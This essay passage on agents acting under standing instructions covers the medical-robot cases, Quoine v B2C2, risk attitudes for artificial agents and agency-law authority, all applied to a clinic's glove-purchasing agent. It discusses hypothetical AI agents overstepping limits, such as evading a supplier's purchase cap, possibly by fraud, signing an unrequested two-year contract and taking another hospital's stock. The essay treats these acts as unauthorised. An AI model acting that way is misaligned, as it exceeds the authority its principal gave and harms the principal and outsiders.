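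- In Case Three, the disease hasn't progressed yet, and someone must decide irreversibly whether to program the robot to give the drug when it does. By the time the robot acts, the stage will be known, as in Case One. But the programmer is as ignorant as the operator in Case Two, and programming the robot to give the drug again cuts each patient's risk from 2/3 to 1/3.

If it is right to program the robot in Case Three and wrong to give the drug in Case One, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

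In all three cases, one patient dies with the drug and two die without it, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference. The cases differ in the justification each patient could be offered. Before the disease progresses, the programmer could tell Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, if they were awake, that the rule halves their own chance of dying. Once the disease has reached the A stage, nobody can say that to Ali, who will live without the drug and die with it. He can only be told that the others matter more because there are two of them. A rule can therefore be justifiable to everyone it might harm as long as nobody knows whom it will harm.

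Francis and Karhu claim only that this gives the rule *some* justification. They acknowledge a case from the literature in which a machine kills healthy people for their organs when this would save several others. Under certain conditions such a machine could improve everyone's chances in advance, yet most people would find it abhorrent.

### Would more information change the answer?

The main objection to the robot example relies on the Principle of Full Information, proposed by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. According to this principle, you should prefer one option to another when you know that you would rightly prefer it if you had all the facts, whatever they turned out to be.

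The programmer in Case Three knows that the disease will reach the A stage, the B stage or the AB stage, and that in each of them a fully informed person should refuse to give the drug. She doesn't need to find out which stage it is, so she should refuse to program the robot. The same reasoning rules out giving the drug in Case Two. If the principle is sound, the patients' ignorance of their own fate doesn't justify giving the drug in either case.

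Francis and Karhu reply that the principle fits badly with the moral common sense that makes Case One look wrong. It is also common sense that we should prevent one death rather than millions of headaches. But people take millions of mild painkillers every day for minor pains, and the extra traffic from delivering them is bound to kill a few people. We can be virtually certain that, if we knew all the facts, we would judge those deaths worse than the headaches. The principle therefore implies that we should stop delivering aspirin for headaches, which hardly anyone believes.

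This reply shows that we can't keep both the principle and the ordinary view about headaches, but it doesn't show which of them to give up. Alastair Norcross used a similar example to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

In their second, more direct reply, Francis and Karhu suppose that there are three drugs instead of one, each tailored to one patient, and that the operator doesn't know the stage. Ali's drug cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. Giving it to him seems as clearly permissible as operating on an unconscious cancer patient when the cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him and the surgery only 1/3. The same goes for Bianca's drug and Annabelle's. Francis and Karhu conclude that if it is permissible to give each drug, it is permissible to give all three together, which has the same effect as giving the single drug in Case Two.

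The Principle of Full Information doesn't forbid any of the three steps. Ali's drug would save him in two of the stages and kill him in the third, so a fully informed person wouldn't always refuse it. The principle forbids giving the three drugs only if we count giving them all as one decision, because together they are certain to kill somebody.

A critic could say that we should judge the acts as a package, since three permissible acts can add up to an impermissible one. Francis and Karhu answer that the case for treating each patient doesn't depend on whether the others have already had their drugs. That seems right to me as far as the patients' own chances go, but it won't persuade someone who objects to the certainty of killing as such. A utilitarian, who thinks one death is always better than two, would give the drug even in Case One, so for her the robot is no counterexample to the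 Reduction to Acts Thesis.

### Must every step be justifiable when it happens?

Johann Frick has defended something close to the many-decisions view. His *Decomposition Test* applies to any procedure that divides into stages, each involving the voluntary action of an agent or of a stand-in for one, such as a programmed machine. Adopting the procedure is permissible only if the action at every stage can be justified to each person at the time it happens. Using the medical robot fails this test because, when the robot gives the drug, nobody can justify doing so to the patient who dies.

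Frick supports the test with the example of 100 children who have paraplegia. A doctor can start a machine that automatically picks ten of them by a fair lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks this is wrong, even if it is a good gamble for every child in advance. Yet he would allow the doctor to give all 100 children a risky pill that predictably kills ten and cures the rest. He says the difference is that the machine's process includes a stage at which it does something unjustifiable to ten particular children.

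Francis and Karhu answer that a machine's behaviour can be neither justified nor unjustified, and that we can ask only whether people were right to program and deploy it. They then change the example so that the doctor presses a button that kills ten children at random, and researchers afterwards use the bodies in a way none of the children had objected to. No later stage now involves doing anything unjustifiable to an identified child. Pressing the button still seems just as wrong as starting the automatic process, so the test can't explain why either is wrong.

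Their answer depends on the machine not being a moral agent. Semler (2025) describes how sceptics about artificial moral agency, including Talbot and colleagues, often base their view on machines' lack of consciousness. A human purchasing agent is a moral agent, so if the manager's instruction leads that person to do something unjustifiable in September, they had a choice then and must answer for it.

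Another problem arises if the programmer can step in later. If it is right to program the medical robot but wrong to give the drug once the stage is known, it may seem right to program the robot and then right to stop it. That would be irrational, because there is no point in programming a robot you know you will stop. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases where nobody can interfere afterwards.

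Alternatively, the original justification may still hold later. They imagine dividing resources among ten people. An equal division gives everyone ten units, while an unequal one gives eight people twelve units each and the other two only five each. If a fair lottery decides who gets which unequal share, each person can expect 10.6 units on average, so everyone has a reason to prefer the lottery to equal division. After the draw, someone could still divide the resources equally, but it seems right to honour the result because there was a lottery.

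The clinic manager can usually intervene. If she hears about a bad order before the agent places it and she lets it go ahead, she can't easily say that her only decision was in January. That defence works better for orders she never hears about.

Francis and Karhu tentatively suggest replacing the Reduction to Acts Thesis with a Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. Under the new thesis, we may program a machine to act in a certain way if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations would be allowed to acquire the disposition to act that way. They leave open whether it is true, partly because an immoral disposition might be bad in itself for a person to have, which isn't a worry for a machine. But judging a rule by the whole pattern of situations it will apply to is useful for standing instructions too.

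### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

Courts have faced a version of this problem with trading software. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two computer programs had made a contract without the knowledge of the people behind them, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind mattered and at what time.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed. The software normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for each unit of Ethereum it sold. The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

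In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the orders on its exchange. The exchange ran short of orders, and B2C2's software began to offer Ethereum at the fallback price. The shortage also caused Quoine's system to classify two customers who had borrowed Ethereum as at risk of default, so it automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available. The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin.

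Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew about the mistake. In Singapore, it is sometimes enough that the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known. But B2C2's software couldn't know anything in the relevant sense, and Boonen found out about the trades only afterwards.

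Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held first that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind. Both programs had worked as designed, so the mistake was about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades. They then considered what would follow if the mistake had been about the terms. Because the software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, they looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he set it to take advantage of that.

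They found that he hadn't. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. To have known about the mistake, he would have had to foresee the whole chain of events that began with Quoine's error. The majority also refused to ask what the parties would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor that night, because they had chosen to let their programs make contracts without a final human check and the court wouldn't add one afterwards.

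This is close to the single-decision view, but the majority qualified it. The trial judge had considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The majority also considered what he, or whoever was running the program, knew up to the moment of the contract. Leaving a program running can therefore be a decision in itself once the person running it learns something new. If Boonen had learned the day before the contract that a fault was emptying the exchange, and had left the software running to profit from it, he couldn't have relied on having been innocent when he wrote the code.

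The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have made of them, knowing the circumstances in which they happened. Boonen's own reaction gave the answer, since he emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority's test was about possible trades in the abstract and left out the state of the market when the real ones took place, which is normally central to whether someone has made a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result unconditionally. He would have given relief partly because nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or any third party.

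Mance's approach is closer to the many-decisions view, since it judges each contract by the facts at the time. I find it more convincing on the fairness of this result, but the majority's rule is easier for traders to rely on. Under Mance's rule, a trader might have to wait to learn whether a court would find a surprising trade reasonable.

The judges were deciding whether contracts with outsiders were valid, not whether B2C2 had authorised its software to make them. Their reasoning also depended on the software being deterministic. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI agent that receives a goal in ordinary language may choose steps that neither its developer nor its user could have listed beforehand, so we can infer less about any particular contract it makes from what they knew at the start.

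### Which answer fits which glove order

Reordering from the usual supplier fits the single-decision view best, as long as nothing relevant has changed since the last order, because the manager has in effect already decided on it. Once the agent learns that another supplier sells the same gloves for less, reordering becomes a choice not to switch, and the agent needs a reason for that choice.

Switching to a cheaper brand fits the authorisation view. The manager's wording supports the switch, so the agent doesn't need new permission each time it compares prices, though it can still choose badly.

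The two-year contract is harder to treat as covered by the same authority. At the present rate, it would settle about 200 orders in advance, including some that the manager might want to reconsider. In Bratman's terms, the agent would be making a new plan for the clinic, which would filter the manager's later options. The many-decisions view fits better here, and the agent should be able to justify the contract without relying on its general instruction to save money.

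The many-decisions view also fits the second account. The medical robot's rule was justifiable in advance because each patient stood to gain from it. The supplier whose limit the agent evades never stood to gain from the manager's instruction, so the instruction gives the supplier no reason to accept what the agent did.

Handing price negotiation to another agent is also a new decision, because it changes who makes the later choices. If the manager has allowed the handover, the negotiator's individual offers can fall under the authority it receives, just as the purchasing agent's choices of brand fall under the authority the manager gave.

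## Should risk be weighed for each decision or for the whole series?

Suppose the clinic's usual supplier charges $400 for an order of gloves and always delivers. A rival charges $300, but one order in ten never arrives, and each time the agent has to spend another $600 on emergency stock. On average the rival costs $360 an order. A manager thinking about one order might still prefer the usual supplier, because she would rather pay $400 than risk paying $900. Over 100 orders from the rival, though, she would expect to pay about $36,000 instead of $40,000. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance that she would pay more is only about 2%.

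The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A *risk neutral* agent ranks options by expected value alone, so it would use the rival even for a single order. A *risk averse* agent will accept a worse average in return for less spread among the results. The manager asked for the lowest cost without saying which attitude to risk she wanted, but the agent can't avoid having one.

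### Standing in for a user or for a designer

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom an artificial agent stands in for. She calls the difficulty of settling this the *moral proxy problem*. The agent might stand in for its user, for whoever would otherwise have made that particular choice, or for a designer or regulator, who decides the behaviour of many copies of the system.

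Thoma's main example is an artificial rescue centre with one team and two fatal accidents. Going to Accident 1 would save one person for certain. Going to Accident 2 would give a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally, so Accident 2 has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives, and a risk-neutral centre sends the team there. She thinks many people would choose Accident 1 even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. Risk neutrality still requires choosing Accident 2, for an average gain of 0.02 lives.

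Suppose a designer must settle 100 of these choices at once, giving the same answer each time, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average and does worse than the safe policy only if 33 or fewer of the 100 attempts succeed. Thoma puts the chance of that at less than 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). She concludes that the designer would be unreasonable to insist on the safe option. Under the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the designer could program either choice, since a person could permissibly make either.

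How convincing this argument is depends on how much better the gamble is on average. In the 34% version, the risky policy would still have about a 46% chance of doing worse than the safe one over 100 choices. It would take more than 30,000 choices to bring that chance below 0.5%.

In Thoma's second, more ordinary case, a self-driving car is approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but a cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

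### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Choosing Accident 2 over Accident 1 is equally likely to gain two lives or lose one. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet with the same odds, a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. The series would earn him $5,000 on average, with the same 0.04% chance of leaving him worse off.

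Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake. He relied on *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It gives each possible outcome $x_i$ a utility $u(x_i)$, and says that a rational person chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of $x_i$ if the person does $a$. The theory leaves room for caution about money, because an extra pound may matter less to someone who already has many. In a seminar talk on the moral proxy problem, Thoma uses the example of a person whose utility is the square root of the money they receive. A certain £100 gives them a utility of 10, while a 50% chance of £300 gives them only about 8.66, so they take the £100 even though the gamble is worth £150 on average.

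Samuelson's proof works backwards from the last toss. Suppose the colleague has already played 99 times. If he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could have reached by then, he would refuse the 100th. An offer of 100 bets is therefore no better to him than an offer of 99. By the same reasoning he would refuse the 99th, and so on back to the first, so he can't consistently refuse one bet and accept 100. Being almost sure to win overall doesn't change this, because the rare losses could reach $10,000 and he has to give them their full weight.

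The proof assumes that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that the result could fail otherwise. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that expected utility theory allows someone to refuse one good bet but accept a long series of them, and argued that this is quite usual. However, this behaviour requires particular kinds of utility function. Economists commonly assume that people worry less about a bet of a given size as they get richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that a longer series is often harder for such people to accept. With one utility function of this kind, a person needs $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once but $1,103 to accept it 11 times, which is $3 more than they would lose if all 11 bets went against them.

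In *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, Chew and Epstein (1987) found that more general theories of preference allow someone to refuse the single bet at every level of wealth and still accept many. According to Ross, Benartzi and Thaler agreed with Samuelson that his colleague was irrational, but thought his mistake was refusing the single bet, out of too much sensitivity to short-term losses, rather than accepting the series.

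Thoma avoids the charge of inconsistency because the two choices in her example belong to different people. The user faces one rescue and may be cautious, while the designer faces 100 and may be bold. The charge is harder to answer when one person faces the whole series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argued that if people judge whole courses of action, a leading theory that permits risk aversion leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replied that arguments of this kind don't defeat such theories.

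Samuelson also said his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, so that the most he could lose was still $100, as with the original single bet. Samuelson called this *subdividing* a risk rather than adding risks. The clinic's glove orders look more like subdivision. The manager has a year's budget to spend anyway, and each order risks about a hundredth of it, so she has little reason to want caution on any one of them.

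### When the outcomes go wrong together

The outcomes are independent in both Samuelson's bet and Thoma's cases. The table shows the results of the bold rescue policy over 100 choices if we don't assume independence. The safe policy would save exactly 100 people in every row.

| How the 100 outcomes relate | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Chance of saving nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
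| Independent | 150 | about 0.04% | almost zero |
| Independent, except for a 5% chance that a shared fault makes every attempt fail | about 143 | about 5% | about 5% |
| All succeed or all fail | 150 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the designer chooses between saving 100 lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300. This is the original dilemma with the numbers of lives multiplied by 100, so anyone entitled to be cautious about one rescue is entitled to be cautious here too. In the middle row, which is probably more realistic, the bold policy still looks attractive on average, but no number of further rescues will bring the chance of total failure below 5%.

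Copies of one system can easily share a fault, because they have the same code and training and may misread similar situations in the same way. In the Quoine case, one forgotten update led to all 13 disputed trades. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) note in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that automated systems are often numerous, fast and correlated, and give the example of sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading.

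The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the cheap rival's deliveries fail one at a time, the emergency purchases average out over the year. But if its only factory closes, the agent may have no gloves coming for weeks, just when the factory's other customers are looking for emergency stock too.

Early warning can reduce this danger. A purchasing agent that notices three missed deliveries in a row can go back to the usual supplier. Samuelson's terms gave his colleague no such option, because he would hear the result only after all 100 tosses and couldn't drop out partway. A designer who releases an update to every car on the same night may also learn of a problem too late to change course.

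### Harm that later successes cannot repair

Independence makes the bold policy safer when gains can make up for losses, as in the rescue case, but it can make the policy riskier when one failure is enough to do irreparable damage. Suppose each of the agent's 100 orders carries a 1% chance of permanently costing the clinic its licence. If the orders are independent, the chance of losing it during the year is about 63%, as with the faulty stock. If all the danger came from one shared cause, such as a single supplier whose certificates might be forged, the chance could be as low as 1% for the whole year.

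A risk-neutral agent doesn't always need to consider the whole series to recognise the danger. If it values the licence at $1 million, an order with a 1% chance of losing it has an expected cost of $10,000, which is more than any discount on gloves would save. When losses and gains add up across decisions, 100 such decisions have 100 times the expected value of one, so a risk-neutral agent makes the same choice whether it considers them singly or together.

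Weighing risk over the whole series still matters for two reasons. First, people tend to treat a 1% chance of disaster as no chance at all, which is harder to do with the 63% chance it adds up to over 100 orders. Second, some losses end the series. A clinic that loses its licence in March makes no savings from April onwards, so an agent that weighs each order by itself will underestimate what it is risking. If the manager will accept only a 1% chance of disaster over the year, each of the 100 orders can carry a risk of about 0.01%, and the agent needs a way to budget that risk across its decisions.

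So weighing risk over the whole series favours bolder decisions only when the outcomes are largely independent, each stake is small and later gains can make up for earlier losses. The manager's bet on missed deliveries probably meets these conditions, as long as the clinic keeps enough gloves in stock to get through a bad week.

### Whose perspective should decide?

Sometimes users and designers have no reason to disagree. If every self-driving car would do better when all of them coordinated, each user could endorse a common setting. Thoma's cases are different because nobody's outcome depends on what the other cars or rescue centres do, so a cautious user gains nothing in her own case when a designer imposes a bolder choice.

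One of Thoma's arguments for the user's perspective is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and governments should perhaps leave each person to decide. That could mean giving agents adjustable risk settings. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse and only 13% to 29% were risk neutral, so a risk-neutral agent would depart from what most users would choose. Thoma adds that users are closer to any harm because they decide to use the agent, may have to supervise it, and may have to live with the memory of an accident. She thinks feeling responsible for a choice would be a considerable burden for users if nobody had even tried to fit it to their own judgement.

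Thoma takes the term "moral proxy" from Millar, who argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that a car's owner should make certain decisions because the owner's life is at risk. That argument doesn't apply to the lane-changing case, where the car's passenger is safe either way and strangers bear the risk. Thoma also rejects a quick appeal to paternalism, because overriding a user's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was the user's to make, which is the question at issue.

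The main argument for the designer's perspective is that designers settle thousands of choices at once. To program a cautious agent for each user, they would have to ignore that more people will almost certainly die as a result. It can also seem unfair to hold one user responsible and not another when both used identical cars in the same way and only one car happened to meet a stumbling pedestrian. But the designer's perspective gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and some of the results will conflict with what those individuals would have decided on reflection.

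Designers usually train a system to maximise its expected score on a performance measure, which makes it risk neutral about that score. Thoma thinks this tacitly endorses the designer's perspective, though in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) she allows that the right perspective may vary with the context.

Thoma thinks her problem also threatens the popular view that users and designers share responsibility for what artificial agents do. If cautious cars cause more deaths overall, it seems unfair to blame designers who were following their users' wishes. It also seems unfair to blame a local authority when a bold rescue centre saves nobody but could have saved one person for certain, if the authority would never have taken that gamble. Negotiation between users and designers doesn't solve this, because they would first have to agree whether they were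 negotiating about one choice or thousands.

Clatterbuck and colleagues defend shared responsibility by comparing who was supervising the car in two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla was driving itself while its driver was supposed to be ready to take over, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, Google's engineers were monitoring the car and the person inside had no supervisory role, so Google was at least partly responsible. They also suggest that developers could offer a limited choice of risk levels, as investment firms do. In one firm's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year and lost at most 14%, while an aggressive one returned 10% and lost up to 44.4%.

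A menu answers part of Thoma's objection because it divides one decision into two. The developer is responsible for the range of options and for describing them honestly, and the user is responsible for picking one. A menu works best when the user bears the losses, as investors do. If most drivers picked the cautious setting in the lane-changing case, the extra people killed would be people who had no part in that choice.

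When developers don't know what a user would want, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. He should get everyone's permission before driving without working seatbelts, but he doesn't need permission to be late because he stopped to fix them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this approach counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial agent that is too cautious, for example, can leave its user much poorer in retirement.

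The designer's total also may not show how gains and losses are distributed among users. If a company gives 100 users a bold investment agent, the group may well end up richer, but the users who lose their savings don't share in the others' profits. The clinic manager is in a better position because the gains and losses from all 100 orders fall on the same budget. Thoma acknowledges in a footnote that people who face a risky decision very often may have reason to be risk neutral about each instance, even from their own perspective. That applies to the manager's routine orders but not to the two-year contract, because if prices collapse the month after the agent signs, the clinic won't have 99 other contracts to make up the loss.

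## Does permission to pursue a goal include permission for the means?

Lawyers have settled on the view that permission to pursue a goal includes permission for some means but not all. Nearly everything the purchasing agent does in a year is a means to the manager's goal of keeping the cupboard stocked at the lowest cost. The agent couldn't place an order if permission for the goal covered none of these means, and could do anything that saved money if it covered every one.

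### What an agent may infer

Lawyers call the stated and implied parts of an agent's authority together its *actual authority*. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's text, the agent must reasonably believe, when it acts, that the principal wishes it to act that way, and the belief must fit her *manifestations*, meaning what she has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, another American teaching text, tells students to check both conditions. An agent has no authority to buy luxury gloves if its belief that the manager wants them is sincere but foolish, or if it got the idea from a supplier's sales representative and not from her.

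Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, an agent may do what the principal designated or implied, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Someone who agrees to drive a parcel across the country for a principal may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to, but not a games console. An auctioneer may accept bids because auctioneers sell things that way.

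The timing matters for a standing instruction. An agent that orders gloves in September needs a reasonable belief in September, and having had one in January isn't enough. The law therefore comes close to the authorisation view, with one permission and many decisions about how to use it. Kolt quotes the Institute's commentary to the same effect: even when the principal's instructions are detailed and clear, the agent must decide what to do at the time it acts. (A big enough change in circumstances can end the authority altogether.)

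Under section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. If the manager always uses "gloves" to mean nitrile gloves, and the agent knows this, an instruction to buy gloves gives it no authority to buy latex ones. If the agent doesn't know of any special meaning, it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, considering the context and its duty of loyalty to her.

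The duty of loyalty bars an agent from interpreting its instructions in a self-serving way. Kolt cites Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Institute's text, for the rule that an agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or an outsider unless the principal consents. The principal therefore doesn't have to list every way an agent might take advantage of her.

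### Where implied authority stops

A principal can't authorise a crime by implication. Under the Institute's section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and must follow the principal's *lawful* instructions. Riedl and Desai likewise say that the principal's authority never supersedes the law. Since the manager can't authorise theft directly, she also can't authorise it by asking for something that theft would achieve.

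It is also doubtful whether permission to pursue a goal covers extraordinary transactions. In one Open Casebook exercise, the adult members of a family own a piece of land together. The others authorise Anne, the head of the family, to settle a lawsuit with Tim, who cuts timber there under a lease. That does not seem to let her transfer ownership of the land to him. Doing so might well end the lawsuit, but relatives who wanted to settle a dispute with their tenant can hardly have expected to lose the land.

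Another exercise shows how an agent can exceed its authority while doing exactly what the principal asked. Pat, a photographer, lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what Pat has said, the manager believes that this is all she may do. A magazine then sends a cheque with a statement on the back that anyone who endorses it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager has no reason to think that Pat wants to give up any claims, so under the test in section 2.01 she has authority to bank the money but not to release the claims. An agent therefore has to consider what other effects an act will have, even when the act is routine.

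Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, observed that the power a principal gives an agent can always be used for more purposes than the principal permits. A purchasing agent with the clinic's credit card can buy almost anything, but it isn't authorised to make every purchase the card's limit allows.

### Why a binding deal may still be unauthorised

Apparent authority can bind the clinic to a contract that the manager had privately forbidden. It depends on what the supplier reasonably believes, not on what the agent believes. The supplier's belief must come from something the manager said or did, so the agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. Riedl and Desai mention a job title, a business card and an email signature as signs an outsider may rely on.

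The rule exists because outsiders usually can't see the principal's private instructions. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but stops them from escaping the consequences of doing so. Riedl and Desai point out that without such protection, a principal could keep the deals that turned out well and disown the rest, and people would soon stop dealing with agents.

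### Applying the test to the gloves

The agent probably has actual authority to switch to a cheaper brand of gloves, since the manager asked for the lowest cost and comparing brands is an ordinary way to get it. But that can change if the agent has learned of a reason to hesitate. If it knows that the nurses sent the cheaper gloves back last spring because they split, it can't reasonably believe that the manager wants more of them. A new agent that couldn't have known about the complaints would have full authority to buy the same gloves.

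The two-year contract isn't necessary, because the agent can keep placing orders one at a time. Whether it is incidental depends on what is normal at the clinic. If the previous buyer signed a one-year supply contract every January and the manager never objected, a new agent could reasonably think that she expects another. That belief would be harder to justify for a two-year contract, particularly if she sets the budget annually. If the clinic has never had a supply contract, the agent's belief that she expects one would be based on little more than its own opinion that the deal is good.

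The second account is the hardest to defend. When a supplier limits how much each customer may buy, customers ordinarily buy the rest elsewhere. If opening another account means pretending to be a different clinic, the agent may well be committing fraud, and the manager's wishes can't make that lawful. If the agent instead opens the account honestly, in the name of the clinic's second site, this may be lawful, but the agent still needs a reason to believe that the manager would want to strain relations with a supplier for a lower price. The agent can't infer this from her silence, because she may not know that the limit exists.

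### Post the letter or burn it

There is also a logical reason why permission doesn't pass automatically from goals to means. Commands can't be true or false, so a logic of commands needs something other than truth for valid inferences to preserve. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas, 2010) describes one common proposal, which is that they preserve satisfaction. You satisfy "post the letter" if you post it. On this proposal, one command follows from another if satisfying the original necessarily satisfies the new one.

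In 1941 the legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out an odd result. Anyone who posts the letter has also made it true that they posted it or burned it. If $!$ stands for "make it the case that", $P$ for posting the letter and $B$ for burning it, then

$$!P \;\Rightarrow\; !(P \lor B)$$

"Post the letter" seems to entail "post the letter or burn it", which burning the letter would satisfy. Someone given the second command directly would normally take it as a choice and feel free to burn the letter. But an assistant whose boss says "post the letter" may not burn it.

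Philosophers disagree about whether Ross's inference is valid, and Vranas thinks nobody can resolve the conflict between their intuitions. He explains much of it by distinguishing a weak and a strong sense in which a reason can support a command, and argues that the inference is valid only in the weak sense. Either way, the boss's order doesn't permit the assistant to burn the letter. If the inference is invalid, the order to post the letter doesn't imply a command to post it or burn it. If the inference is valid, the original order still stands, and burning the letter breaks it. An act can satisfy a command that follows from the boss's order and still not be permitted.

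Burning the letter defeats the boss's purpose, but an act that serves that purpose can also be unauthorised. Suppose the assistant has no stamp, steals one from a colleague's desk and posts the letter. The assistant has fully carried out the order, but the order did not give permission to steal the stamp.

### Sufficient, necessary and incidental means

A means is *sufficient* if it would achieve the goal. If every sufficient means were permitted, a principal who permitted one goal would permit almost anything. Suppose that placing an order with the rival, $M$, is enough to fill the cupboard, $G$. Then placing the order and also insulting the usual supplier is enough to fill it:

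$$(M \rightarrow G) \;\Rightarrow\; \big((M \land X) \rightarrow G\big)$$

Here $X$ can be any other act that doesn't stop the order from working. If we know only that a plan will fill the cupboard, we don't know its other effects, which the manager may object to.

A means is *necessary* if the goal can't be achieved without it. Requiring necessity rules out the insult, because the order would fill the cupboard just as well without it. It also connects the means to what the principal wants. If she wants a parcel driven across the country and knows that the van runs on petrol, she has to either accept that somebody will buy petrol or give up on the delivery. This argument doesn't apply when a means is only one of many that would suffice, because she could reject it and still achieve her goal.

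However, a strict test of necessity would leave the agent with too little authority. The driver needs petrol but could buy it at any of several stations, so no particular purchase is necessary. The word "incidental" in section 2.02 covers the ordinary ways of doing what the task requires, so the driver can choose one station without separately justifying that choice over the others.

Authorising every necessary means can also give the agent too much authority, because the principal may not know what her goal will require. Suppose that during a shortage the only gloves left in town belong to the hospital next door, which won't sell them. The agent could fill the cupboard only by taking them, but the manager would presumably rather leave it empty. The fact that a goal requires certain means doesn't show that the principal would still want the goal if she knew this. The agent must therefore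 also reasonably believe that she wishes it to use those means.

### Filling the gaps in an instruction

If a goal settles so little about means, the agent must base its beliefs about what the principal wants partly on something else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, look for that other source in the economics and law of contracts. A complete contract would cover every action in every possible situation, but real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time and courts can't verify every fact. A promise to deliver peas on Tuesday for a fixed price doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

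Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention vases either. They say this is because the written words are only part of the mover's contract. Courts and social customs supply further terms, and a mover who ignores them may have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed. The mover and the customer both know this beforehand, so a short contract is enough.

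A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, most people would want the mover to keep going even if that meant breaking the vase, but they might not if the vase were sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to predict what a community would condemn, which they distinguish from learning one person's preferences. The purchasing agent could learn that the manager would be delighted to get around the supplier's limit without learning whether other people in the trade regard doing so as cheating.

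Implied authority helps a human agent act on an incomplete instruction. Riedl and Desai see a similar role in software for *value alignment*, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values. In their delivery example with the $100 limit, an agent that paid $95 for a private courier instead of $75 for the postal service would probably be within its authority if the post had recently been unreliable, because the limit left room for judgement about reliability.

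Their grocery example is harder. A shopping agent could reasonably infer that its user wants everything at the best price. But if bird flu had just pushed up egg prices, it would have to decide whether the user would rather pay a lot for eggs or go without. One real shopping bot bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Its authority to buy them is in question only because of the price.

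### The stranger on the waiting list

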